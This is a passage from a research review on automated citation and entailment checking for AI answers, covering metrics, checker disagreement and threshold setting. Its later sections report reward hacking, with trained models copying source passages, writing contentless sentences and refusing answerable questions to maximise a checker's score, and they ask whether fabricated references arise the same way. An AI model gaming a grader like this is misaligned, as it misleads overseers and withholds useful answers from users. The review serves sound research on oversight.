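A missing document can make an honest claim look invented. In *GroundedGEO*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lowers the rank of products whose descriptions make unsupported claims. When all the supporting records were available, 75 percent of the honest, detailed descriptions ranked in the top three. That fell to 45 percent when the researchers removed the records supporting the descriptions' added claims, even though the descriptions stayed the same.

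Many checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time, which makes long documents a problem. One solution is to cut the passage into overlapping windows and accept the claim if any window supports it. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used windows of 600 characters and warn that checking only the opening of each passage makes the unsupported-citation rate look several times higher. This method can fail when the evidence is split between windows. If George Harrison's date of birth is in one window and the release date of his album is in another, no single window supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out.

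Another solution is to search the document for the most relevant paragraphs. Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, found that for 98 percent of the claims that had a relevant paragraph, a simple word-matching search placed at least one in its top 20. Picking the best three was harder, and one of their trained models included a relevant paragraph 86 percent of the time. Some benchmarks, including the one Hwang and colleagues studied, avoid the search by asking the system under test to supply its own excerpts. The system could then end an excerpt just before a sentence that qualifies it, and the checker would not receive that sentence.

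In the last two steps, the checker gives the comparison a score, and a threshold converts the score into a verdict. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a small model that writes cited reports on a laptop, and counted a claim as supported if a checker scored it at least 0.5 out of 1. In one test condition, 45 percent of the claims met that threshold. The figure would have been 58 percent with a threshold of 0.3 and 35 percent with a threshold of 0.7. The main finding, that the model cites more accurately when it sees more of each source, held at every threshold. Comparisons made with one checker can therefore be sound even when the absolute rates depend on an arbitrary threshold.

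Chaganti also ran a second checker on the same 9,226 claims. One checker rated 51 percent of them as supported and the other 52 percent, but their verdicts differed on a quarter of the claims. About 1,100 claims passed only the first checker and about 1,200 passed only the second, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the totals. Chaganti did not compare either checker with human readers.

### Citation recall and citation precision

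Verdicts on single claims have to be combined into a score for the whole answer. The most widely used scores come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*.

- Citation recall is the share of sentences in the answer that their cited passages, taken together, entail. A sentence with no citation counts as a failure.
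- Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. A citation fails if it doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other citations still support the sentence without it. If the citations together don't support the sentence, all of them fail.

The precision rule is close to the deletion test for idle premises, except that a source also counts if it would be enough by itself. If a sentence cites two independent trials and each supports it on its own, both count.

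Later papers often combine citation precision and recall into one number, citation F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If every sentence in an answer is supported but half of the citations are useless, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. According to *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), the usual checker for these scores is TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on labelled examples of entailment.

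When Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human annotators, it agreed with them 85.1 percent of the time on citation recall and 77.6 percent on citation precision. ALCE was weakest at identifying irrelevant citations, and the annotators judged a third of those it flagged to be acceptable. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the checker's inability to recognise partial support.

Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Zelcorin halves the risk of stroke and leaves the blood within a day", and cites both the positive trial, which reports both facts, and the dosing study, which reports only the second. ALCE counts the dosing study as irrelevant because it doesn't support the whole sentence and the trial does so on its own. Yet the dosing study may well be the better authority on how fast the drug leaves the blood. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a real case of this kind and proposes splitting the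 sentence into single claims before scoring.

The scores also depend on how much text a single citation covers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better*, divided documents into numbered chunks and asked models to cite the chunks. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text in total. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, one large model's precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence chunks. Part of that rise comes from the metric itself, which counts a whole chunk as relevant if any part of it is.

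Chunk size even changed which model scored best. With two-sentence chunks, a model with 8 billion parameters had a citation F1 of 0.54, while models with 70 and 120 billion parameters both scored about 0.4. With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than the smaller one. Wang and colleagues argue that lenient scoring does not fully explain the effect, because recall, which depends on the cited text as a whole, usually fell when the chunks became very large.

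### Trained classifiers and language-model judges

There are two main kinds of entailment checker. A trained classifier is a fairly small model that has learned from thousands of labelled pairs of texts and outputs a probability of entailment. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions.

Trained classifiers had a poor reputation for a time because they learned shortcuts. In 2018, researchers found that a classifier could often predict the right label without the source, because the people who wrote the training examples tended to use words such as "not" and "nobody" in contradictions. In 2019, researchers found that classifiers tended to accept any claim whose words all appeared in the source. For example, a classifier might accept the claim "The patient had a stroke" when the source reads "The nurse who treated the patient had a stroke", although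 the nurse had the stroke.

More recent classifiers do better, although shared words still mislead them. Goo and colleagues tested a classifier called AttrScore-3B on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people have matched with research abstracts. Abstracts that supported a claim shared hardly more words with it than abstracts that refuted it, so counting shared words would have been almost useless. AttrScore gave the supporting abstracts an average score of 0.83 and the refuting ones 0.50, so it evidently responds to more than vocabulary. But the refuting abstracts still scored much higher than unrelated passages from the right paper, which averaged 0.20 on a different collection.

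Li and colleagues took second place in a 2026 competition to classify pairs of a claim and a cited paper as supported, overstated, merely on the same topic, or irrelevant. Their system averaged 89.5 out of 100 on macro-F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the four labels. In their own tests, the largest of its classifiers accepted 94 percent of the supported claims and only 2.5 percent of the others. (Some test claims cited papers that may also have appeared in the training data, so these figures are probably a little high.)

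The checker still makes the familiar mistake of accepting unsupported claims because their wording closely matches the cited paper. One claim took a training mechanism from the cited paper and attributed it to a different kind of system. Another described "adapters", which are small additions to a neural network, as pieces of hardware. The checker labeled both claims as supported with high confidence.

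Li and colleagues' model, which was built on DeBERTa, probably performed best because it was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on. Goo and colleagues tested a general-purpose DeBERTa classifier trained on everyday sentences and encyclopedia claims, and it accepted only 25 percent of the supported claims in SciFact.

Even that classifier was better than it looks. One way to measure how well a checker separates good citations from bad ones, whatever its threshold, is to see how often it scores a randomly chosen good citation above a randomly chosen bad one. The general-purpose DeBERTa did so 90 percent of the time, AttrScore 88 percent and GPT-4o, as a language-model judge, 87 percent. With only 208 test pairs, these results are effectively equal, and the checkers differed mainly in the thresholds they used.

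GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about the best judges available now. Language-model judges have other advantages, since they can apply rules such as "ignore rounding" and give reasons that a person can inspect. Their verdicts, like those of some trained classifiers, also depend on the instructions. When Goo and colleagues reworded AttrScore's prompt, the share of supported claims it accepted fell from 94 to 87 percent, while the share of unsupported claims it rejected rose from 48 to 72 percent.

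### The same answers under five checkers

Goo and colleagues then tested how much the choice of checker matters for real output. They had four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters answer questions that require several research papers. Each model worked within two published systems for summarising the literature, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also without either. The researchers kept the retrieved papers fixed so that only the writing and citing varied. They then ran five checkers on the same answers.

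For models working without either system, the unsupported-citation rate was about 3 percent with the most lenient checker and roughly 14 to 18 percent with the strictest, the general-purpose DeBERTa. On the same answers, the strictest checker's rate was three to six times the most lenient one's. Two papers that report unsupported-citation rates of 5 and 15 percent may therefore have tested equally good systems.

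The checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences, using a measure of agreement on flags: twice the number of citations that both checkers flagged, divided by the total number of flags. It was only 0.27 to 0.30. Agreement on which citations were supported, measured the same way, was 0.90 to 0.96. The published percentages imply these counts:

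| Pair of checkers | Flags by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column shows the highest agreement each pair could have reached, given how many citations each checker flagged. AttrScore and DeBERTa come fairly close to that limit. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus many others, so the two differ mostly in strictness. The disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o is more worrying. They flagged similar numbers of citations but had only five in common, so changing a threshold would not make them agree. The counts are small, though, and the confidence interval for that pair's agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

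Nobody labelled these 300 sentences by hand, so we cannot tell which checker was right. Goo and colleagues point out that a majority vote would not settle it either, because it would rely on the same unverified judgments.

### How a checker's errors distort the rate

SciFact has human labels, so Goo and colleagues can report each checker's recall and specificity on it. Recall here is the share of supported citations that the checker accepts, which is different from citation recall in ALCE. Specificity is the share of unsupported citations that it flags. AttrScore had a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54, while DeBERTa had 0.25 and 0.97. GPT-4o was in between, at 0.46 and 0.92.

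Suppose a report has 1,000 citations, of which 100 are unsupported, and the checkers make errors at the same rates.

| | Lenient checker (AttrScore) | Strict checker (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported citations caught, out of 100 | 54 | 97 |
| Supported citations wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 675 |
| Total flagged | 144 | 772 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 13% |

The true unsupported-citation rate is 10 percent, but the lenient checker would give a rate of 14.4 percent and the strict one 77.2 percent. The lenient checker's rate is close only because its 46 misses offset about half of its 90 false alarms. An editor who used the strict checker would find nearly every bad citation but would have to reread three quarters of the report.

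The checker raises many false alarms mainly because so many of the citations are supported. If only 20 of the 1,000 citations were unsupported, the lenient checker would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

These error rates can't be used to correct the figures from the real answers. At its SciFact error rate, the strict checker would flag 75 percent of citations even if all of them were good, but it flagged only 14 to 18 percent of the real ones. The lenient checker would flag at least 10 percent, but it flagged as few as 3 percent. Both must wrongly flag good citations much less often in the models' answers than in SciFact. One likely reason is that models often stay close to the wording of the passage they cite, while people wrote the SciFact claims in their own words.

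Goo and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the checkers to the strict ones rejecting good citations. That is plausible, but nobody can say how much of the gap this explains without human labels for the real answers.

### A threshold with a guarantee

If checkers rank citations reasonably well and differ mainly in the score they require to count a citation as supported, that threshold should be chosen carefully. Goo and colleagues set it with split conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a minimum rate of catching unsupported citations and works with any checker that gives scores.

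To set a cutoff score, someone first runs the checker on citations that people have labelled unsupported. If there are 99 of these and the user is willing to miss 10 percent of unsupported citations, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. The checker then flags every later citation that scores at or below the cutoff.

This works because a new unsupported citation, if it comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, is equally likely to take any position when all 100 scores are ranked from lowest to highest. If it ranks among the lowest 90, its score is no higher than the 90th lowest labelled score, so the rule flags it. The probability of catching it is therefore at least 90 percent. In general, with *n* labelled cases and a tolerance of α, the threshold is the *k*th lowest labelled score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

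The extra 1 matters when there are few labels. With 25 labelled cases and the same tolerance, *k* is 24, and the rule caught 92 percent in simulations, compared with only 85 percent for the ordinary 90th percentile of the 25 scores.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the checker is. A useless checker would meet it too, but only by flagging about 90 percent of the good citations. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled cases, so an unlucky set can give a lower catch rate.

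The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new unsupported citation is as likely as any of the labelled ones to take any place in the ranking. This assumption fails when the labelled cases are easier than the real ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using passages from elsewhere in the right paper, which the checker easily identified as irrelevant (average score 0.20). They then applied it to SciFact claims that people had judged unsupported, which averaged 0.50. A threshold meant to catch 90 percent of unsupported claims caught 37 percent, and one meant to catch 98 percent caught 61 percent.

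The SciFact cases are unusually hard because the abstracts are about the right subject but contradict the claim. Real citation errors presumably fall somewhere between the easy and hard sets. To catch 90 percent of the hard cases, Goo and colleagues had to raise the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83, and then about 46 percent of the citations in the models' answers needed review. At the lower threshold, only about 3 percent of OpenScholar's citations and 6 percent of PaperQA2's needed review, but that threshold is adequate only when bad citations are easy to spot.

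Exchangeability would also fail if a developer trained the model to pass the checker, because the unsupported citations that remained would be those with high scores.

Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system being checked and using them to set a new threshold. But the checker flags only citations with low scores, so the sample would miss unsupported citations that it passed, and the new threshold would be too low. A random sample of all citations would avoid this, but it takes more work. If 5 percent of citations are unsupported, someone would have to label about 2,000 to find 100 unsupported ones.

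Their software tries to replace the citations it flags rather than delete them. It uses a word-matching search to find a better source among the other retrieved passages, then has the checker confirm the replacement. In a test where the right passage was known, the search ranked it first 69 percent of the time. The search helped less on the real answers, because usually none of the retrieved passages supported the claim. In one such case, a model wrote that a training method called unsupervised fine-tuning may need further "alignment" to work best, and cited a passage that only compared fine-tuning with retrieval-augmented generation. The software marked the citation as unverified and left the sentence for a person to review.

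### How often checkers agree with people

Studies that compare checkers with people have reached very different conclusions. Hwang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The researchers agreed with it 69 percent of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75 percent of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the judge was more lenient, calling a claim fully supported when the researcher did not. The comparison covered 80 claims, so there were only about 25 disagreements, but a split of roughly 21 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

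Xia and colleagues tested three language-model judges on 370 claims about products, such as claims about certification by an independent body. They decided beforehand that a judge needed a macro-F1 of at least 0.75 and a kappa of at least 0.60 to pass. All three failed, and the best reached a macro-F1 of only 0.37 and a kappa of 0.44. Two human annotators agreed well on the same claims, with a kappa of 0.83.

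That result partly reflects how hard the test was. A judge had to choose among five labels for each claim: supported by an independent source, documented by the product listing, merely asserted by the seller, unsupported, or impossible to settle from the evidence. The macro-F1 standard was also very demanding, because it gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Even the labels that the researchers had assigned when they built the claims scored only 0.69, because they never used the "independent source" label, which the annotators gave to 13 claims.

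The best judge did much better on the simpler question of whether a claim was unsupported. It flagged 144 claims, and the annotators agreed with 136 of those flags. It missed 30 unsupported claims. These counts imply a kappa of about 0.79 for the two-way decision, nearly as high as the two annotators' agreement on all five labels. The other judges were worse, and one caught only 27 percent of the unsupported claims. All three accepted unsupported claims more often than they rejected supported ones.

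Wang and colleagues report more favourable results. They labelled 200 statements themselves and compared their scores with those of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The citation F1 scores matched exactly for 81 percent of the statements, with a kappa of 0.71. Seo and colleagues reported a higher kappa for CiteTrace's judge.

| Study | What people judged | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
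| Gao and colleagues | Citation recall in ALCE | 85% | not given |
| Gao and colleagues | Citation precision in ALCE | 78% | not given |
| Hwang and colleagues | Whether a claim was fully supported | 69% | not given |
| Wang and colleagues | Citation F1 of a statement | 81% | 0.71 |
| Xia and colleagues, best judge | Five kinds of support | 63% | 0.44 |
| The same judge | Unsupported or not | 90% | about 0.79 |

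The number of labels explains some of these differences, as the last two rows show, and the choice of labellers probably explains some more. Wang and colleagues knew the scoring rules well because they had chosen them, although they did not know which model had written each statement. Hwang's study used outside researchers, who had their own ideas of what full support requires.

Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. If most citations in a sample are plainly good or plainly bad, almost any competent judge will do well. If nearly all the citations are good, as in the answers that Goo and colleagues studied, two checkers can agree on 92 percent of verdicts and still have a kappa of only 0.26.

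Checkers also do not err in a consistent direction. The judges in the studies by Hwang and Xia were too lenient, while GPT-4o was far too strict in the studies by Goo and Choi. The type of claim may matter. A judge may tend to accept a fluent claim when the excerpt is on the same subject. When a technical claim uses different terms from the source, as in many scientific papers, a judge without specialist knowledge may not see that they mean the same thing. Choi and colleagues found that small differences in terminology led GPT-4o to reject correct citations. Users would therefore benefit from testing a checker on the kind of text they plan to check.

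### Judging citations by more than entailment

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that even a perfect entailment checker would be a poor way to evaluate citations. Most evaluations rate a claim as supported, unsupported or sometimes "partially supported", based only on the claim and the cited source. *CiteEval* also considers the user's question, the rest of the answer and all the other documents the system retrieved.

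The zelcorin sources show why this might help. Suppose a system retrieves both the positive trial and the review article that repeats its result, but cites only the review. An entailment checker passes the citation. A reader would prefer the trial, but the checker can't account for that because it never receives the trial.

To test their approach, Xu and colleagues collected human ratings of citation quality in several subject areas and built automatic scores that follow the same principles. These scores matched the human ratings better than existing metrics did, which is good evidence that people care about more than entailment when they rate a citation. The result doesn't show how much of what they care about bears on whether the claim is true.

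Choi and colleagues' program, CiteGuard, tests whether a human author would have cited a work in a given passage, rather than whether the work entails the claim. It receives a passage with a citation removed and tries to find the missing paper. It can search a large database by relevance or number of citations, look for phrases inside papers, and read the text around the passage. On 130 passages from computer science, it found the paper the author had cited 68.1 percent of the time with its best language model, compared with 69.2 percent for people.

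People miss almost a third of the original citations, which suggests that many passages have more than one suitable citation. Choi and colleagues had experts judge the alternatives that CiteGuard proposed and accept those with evidence at least as strong as the original's. When one version could suggest up to five papers, the experts approved at least one for 88 percent of the passages. CiteGuard was much worse at finding the author's citation in biomedicine, where it succeeded only 28 percent of the time.

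This approach suits citations that give credit or point to background reading, where the source doesn't need to entail the claim. It is a weaker test of whether a source supports a claim. In medicine, about 17 percent of the quotations in published articles misstate their source in some way, and a program that perfectly reproduced authors' choices would reproduce those errors. In the beta amyloid literature that Greenberg studied, such a program would have cited the four supportive papers and left out the six critical ones.

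## What models learn when they are trained to pass an entailment check

A developer can use an entailment checker to train a model as well as to test it. The simplest reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts, so an answer scores 0.9 if nine of its ten sentences pass. In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each question. The training program then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

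Before training, a high score on the entailment check is a fair sign that the sources support the answer, because nothing has pushed the model towards answers that score well for other reasons. Training favours whatever raises the score. If there is an easier way to raise it than using the sources accurately, the model will probably learn to do that instead, and the score will stop measuring how well the sources support the answer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

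Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that copying is the easier way to pass the check in this case. They gave models questions with a few retrieved passages and told them to answer from the passages in their own words. The models did not write citations, so the checker compared each sentence with all of the passages.

### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as the model's own otherwise. A checker seldom rejects a copied sentence, since a passage entails the sentences it contains. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from ASQA, a collection of factual questions that need long answers, and the checker rejected 4.2 percent of the copied sentences and 15.3 percent of the model's own. The gap was similar on a different collection,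 where human labelers found errors in 1.9 percent of copied sentences and 12.2 percent of the others.

The effect on the reward follows from simple algebra. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copies, s_c the share of those that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts. The copied sentences contribute ρs_c to the reward R and the others contribute (1 − ρ)s_a, so

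R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

Suppose the checker accepts 80 percent of the sentences the model writes itself and 95 percent of those it copies. If the model copies 40 percent of its sentences, the reward is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.86. If it copies 80 percent, the reward rises to 0.92, even though the sentences it writes itself are fewer and no more reliable.

Even without training, choosing answers by this score favours copying. When the researchers had each model write eight answers to a question and picked the one with the highest score, the chosen answers contained more copied text for every model and every collection of questions.

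The reward is meant to teach a model to make accurate statements of its own, and a copied sentence doesn't show that the model can do this. Copying can still be useful. A lawyer may want the exact words of a ruling, and another team has trained models to copy more so that they would invent less.

### What the models did instead

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA. The copy share in the table is the percentage of words in copied runs. It can't be used as ρ in the formula because the formula counts sentences. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it when given the question but no passages, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column is the percentage of the reference's short answers that appear in the model's answer.

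| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty for change | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the answers got much worse. The model copied nearly twice as much, wrote about a fifth as many words and gave far fewer of the right answers. By the end, 81 percent of its answers contained no sentences of the model's own.

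Copying can't explain the whole rise in the reward. At the acceptance rates measured before training, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would score about 96, but the reward reached 98.9. The model must also have avoided sentences that the checker might reject, which is easier in a 14-word answer.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. After plain GRPO, it copied very little and mostly wrote sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward was 99.8 out of 100, but it gave only 0.5 percent of the right answers.

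The two penalties were meant to prevent this. The first, a KL penalty, lowers the reward as the model's word choices move away from the original model's. With this penalty, copying stayed at the original level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions and wrote more empty sentences. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would not help, because it would reduce both the gain in reward and the use of the shortcut.

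The second penalty subtracts points for copied words, with a weight meant to cancel the advantage of copying. The model copied much less, but it declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. A typical refusal was one sentence saying that the passages do not contain the answer. The checker must have accepted nearly nine in ten of these refusals, or the average reward could not have reached 92. A separate language model judged that, across all the models and collections, almost half of the refusals after this kind of training were wrong because the passages answered the question at least in part.

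The model was exploiting two weaknesses. The reward gives the maximum score to an answer that says almost nothing, and the checker sometimes accepts false claims that information is missing from the passages. A better checker might fix the second problem but not the first, because a refusal or a sentence with little content can be accurate.

DPO, a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also increased copying. Copying still increased, but by less, when the researchers chose pairs in which both answers copied about equally. The model apparently learned to stay close to the passages because the better-supported answers did.

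### Scoring each sentence separately

GRPO rewards or penalizes every sentence in an answer equally, so it makes a copied sentence more likely when the answer scores high and an accurate original sentence less likely when the answer scores low. In answers generated before training, GRPO would have encouraged 72.0 percent of the copied sentences it affected and 75.5 percent of the good original ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

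Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if it is neither copied nor empty and the passages support it. The credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, where p is the checker's estimate of the probability that the passages support the sentence, or zero if p is below 0.5. A sentence with p = 0.75 receives 0.58 and one with p = 0.9 receives 0.85. The program then subtracts the average credit of all the sentences written for that question and divides by the standard deviation.

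Suppose the model writes two answers of three sentences each. Both have two good original sentences, but the third sentence is copied in answer A and unsupported in answer B. If the checker assigns full confidence to every verdict, the two methods adjust the likelihood of the sentences as follows, with positive numbers making a sentence more likely.

| Sentence | Plain GRPO | Sentence credit |
|---|---|---|
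| A: two good original sentences | +1 | +0.71 |
| A: copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| B: two good original sentences | −1 | +0.71 |
| B: unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

Under plain GRPO, answer B could also have caught up with answer A by deleting its unsupported sentence, so writing less pays.

The researchers trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters this way and tested each on five collections of questions, three of them not used in training. As measured by a language model not used in the training, the error rate in the models' own sentences fell in all 20 combinations of model and collection, by a median of 38 percent. The number of supported original sentences per answer rose by a median of 46 percent. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every combination.

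The training reward was a poor guide to which method worked best. The sentence-credit models averaged 90.6 on the original reward, and the models trained with the KL penalty averaged 92.7. Yet two language-model judges preferred the sentence-credit answers in about 56 percent of direct comparisons, counting ties as half.

The shortcuts returned when the researchers removed parts of the method. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Removing the test for empty sentences doubled the error rate on one of the new collections.

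Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one. For each of 250 questions, they checked one original sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B. They judged 33.2 percent of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after, a drop of a quarter. The automatic judge had found a drop of 38 percent for the same model and collection. The difference could be partly chance, but the human result is safer to rely on.

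It is also unclear how much more a reader learns from the new answers. The judges rated them about equal to the original models' answers. On the three collections with reference answers, the share of key points that the models covered rose only from 45.0 to 46.8 percent. Many of the additional uncopied sentences presumably replaced copied ones with the same content. The method also does not penalise repetition, so a model could in principle earn credit for making the same point twice.

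The method also counts a close paraphrase as original, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than before in 17 of the 20 combinations. It gives no credit for a justified refusal. The trained models attempted most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and when they did, the judge usually preferred the original refusal. Pham and colleagues ran each competing method only once per model, and nobody has yet reported results for larger models.

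### Rewarding citations without checking them

If a reward counts citations without checking them, a model can learn an even simpler shortcut and invent the sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether such rewards explain why chatbots make up references. He preregistered his predictions and methods, publishing them before he queried any models.

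His 900 questions covered American case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third were about well-known sources, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about things for which no source exists. He tested three open models in four versions each. One was the base model, which only predicts text, and the other three came from later stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. In post-training, a model first learns to imitate example answers and is then usually trained with rewards.

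Asking for citations lowered the estimated share of answers with an invented reference from 9.0 to 0.8 percent in the base models, mostly because they stopped citing anything. In the post-trained models, the share rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent. When Naboulsi instead asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the post-trained models invented references in about 45 percent of answers, so length explains only part of the rise.

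Naboulsi later added three more models, and the difference shrank to 41.5 points. One of the three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model: its rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when he asked for citations. The fall in base models is therefore not a reliable finding, though the rise in post-trained models is.

His main prediction about training failed. He reasoned that if post-training teaches models to invent references because they look good, invented references should increase most for obscure sources, where a model can't recall the real reference and is most likely to invent one. Invented references did become much more common with post-training, but not especially for obscure sources. With 12 models, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he predicted. With 15, the chance was 83 percent, and the estimated effect was slightly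 in the opposite direction.

Naboulsi also built a simple program that scored answers on how many references they had and how plausible the references looked, but not on whether they existed. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's 86 percent of the time. Among pairs with the same number of references, this fell to 52 percent, so the program was mostly rewarding the number of references. The result shows which answers such a reward would favour, but not that anyone trained these models with one.

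His verdict on whether invented references are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". A post-trained model may invent them simply because it is trying to follow an instruction to cite sources and can't look any up. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

Another of his results counts against the reward explanation. Most of the increase had already appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate examples and receive no reward. The later stages added some more. Imitation seems to have caused most of the increase, unless the examples themselves came from models trained on rewards.

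The rates are uncertain. The study used a language model with web search to judge which references were real, and its judgments became stricter partway through. The whole procedure was right about 72 percent of the time on a sample that Naboulsi labelled himself. The models tested are also much older and smaller than the best current ones, and none could search for sources.

An entailment check would catch these invented citations, because there is no document to compare with the claim. The study is therefore a reason to check citations before rewarding them, but not to avoid entailment rewards. Other research has found that models trained on human approval can also become better at persuading human graders that wrong answers are right.

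### When rewarding supported steps seems to help

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful use of an entailment check in training. The models answered questions that required linking facts from several documents. For some questions, the documents lacked a necessary fact, so the right response was "I don't know".

The reward is based on the final answer, and its size depends on how the model performed before training. If the model answered a share *x* of the questions correctly and a share *y* wrongly, a correct answer scores *y*, a wrong one scores −*x*, and an unnecessary "I don't know" scores 0. Qwen2.5-7B started at 59.2 percent right and 16.3 percent wrong on the main collection, so a right answer would score 0.163 and a wrong one −0.592. When the documents contain the answer, guessing would then score better on average than "I don't know" only if the model had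 at least a 78 percent chance of being right.

The entailment check only adjusts how this reward affects each reasoning step. Training reinforces only the supported steps when an answer scores above the group's average, and discourages only the unsupported steps when it scores below. A model therefore can't earn a reward by writing supported steps that lead to a wrong answer.

During training with FaithRL, the share of Qwen's steps that the checker accepted rose from 51.4 to 82.5 percent. That share hardly changed under plain GRPO with a reward for correct answers. On average across three collections, the two methods gave about the same share of correct responses (82.4 percent for FaithRL and 82.8 for GRPO), but FaithRL gave about half as many wrong ones (7.3 percent compared with 14.4). With Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL gave more correct responses and fewer wrong ones than GRPO.

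Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. On questions that the documents did answer, FaithRL was less accurate than GRPO for both models on all three collections. On the main collection, Qwen's accuracy on these questions was 54.2 percent with FaithRL and 65.9 percent with GRPO. FaithRL made up for this on the unanswerable questions.

The step check also contributed less than the new reward for final answers, as tests of each part on Qwen show.

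| Training | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| With the new answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| With the step check only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| With both (FaithRL) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

The step check made the model less accurate when used alone. It raised the share of correct responses by 2.6 points and lowered the share of wrong ones by 1.5 points when added to the new answer reward.

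FaithRL differs in several ways from the reward that led to copying, probably the most important being that the final answer has to be right. A model that writes "A film was made" gets no reward, however well the documents support the statement. The training experiment with GRACE also kept a reward for the right answer and, like FaithRL, improved both answers and steps.

The check is also harder to satisfy. It compares each step with a short list of the facts needed to answer the question, so a true statement about something else in the documents fails. Gui and colleagues took these facts from the dataset's annotations. Under the check's instructions, steps that only describe a plan or repeat what the model has already written also fail. That should make it harder to pad the reasoning with useless steps.

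These rules would still accept a copied sentence if it contained one of the necessary facts. Gui and colleagues did not measure copying, but in the examples they print, the trained model quotes long passages from the documents, and one chain of thought quotes the same passage twice. Copying may matter less in reasoning, where quoting the right passage can be a useful step towards the answer, than in an answer meant to explain something in the model's own words.

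They also report no results from a checker that was not used in training, so some of the rise from 51.4 to 82.5 percent may reflect quirks of the training checker. Results on school arithmetic problems, which were not part of the training, give some evidence of a wider benefit. The model solved 86.9 percent of these problems after FaithRL and 72.3 percent after GRPO. The share of steps that agreed with the reference solutions was 74.1 percent after FaithRL and 67.5 percent after GRPO.

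The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. Pham and colleagues did not test whether adding a reward for correct answers would have stopped the copying. Such a reward requires questions with known answers, and FaithRL's check also requires a list of the necessary facts. Someone training a model to write long research reports would usually have neither the answers nor the list.

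## The argument for relying on entailment checks in oversight

People who oversee an AI system often can't judge its answers directly, because the answers are too numerous or need expertise they lack. Citations seem to offer a way around this problem. Even if an overseer can't tell whether an answer is true, a program can compare it with its sources. The argument for relying on that comparison has five premises:

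1. The checker reads the real and complete source.
2. Its verdict tracks support, so it accepts claims that the source supports and rejects the rest.
3. A claim that its source supports is more likely to be true.
4. What holds of single claims holds of the answer built on them.
5. All of this remains so when developers train models to pass the check, or select the answers that pass.

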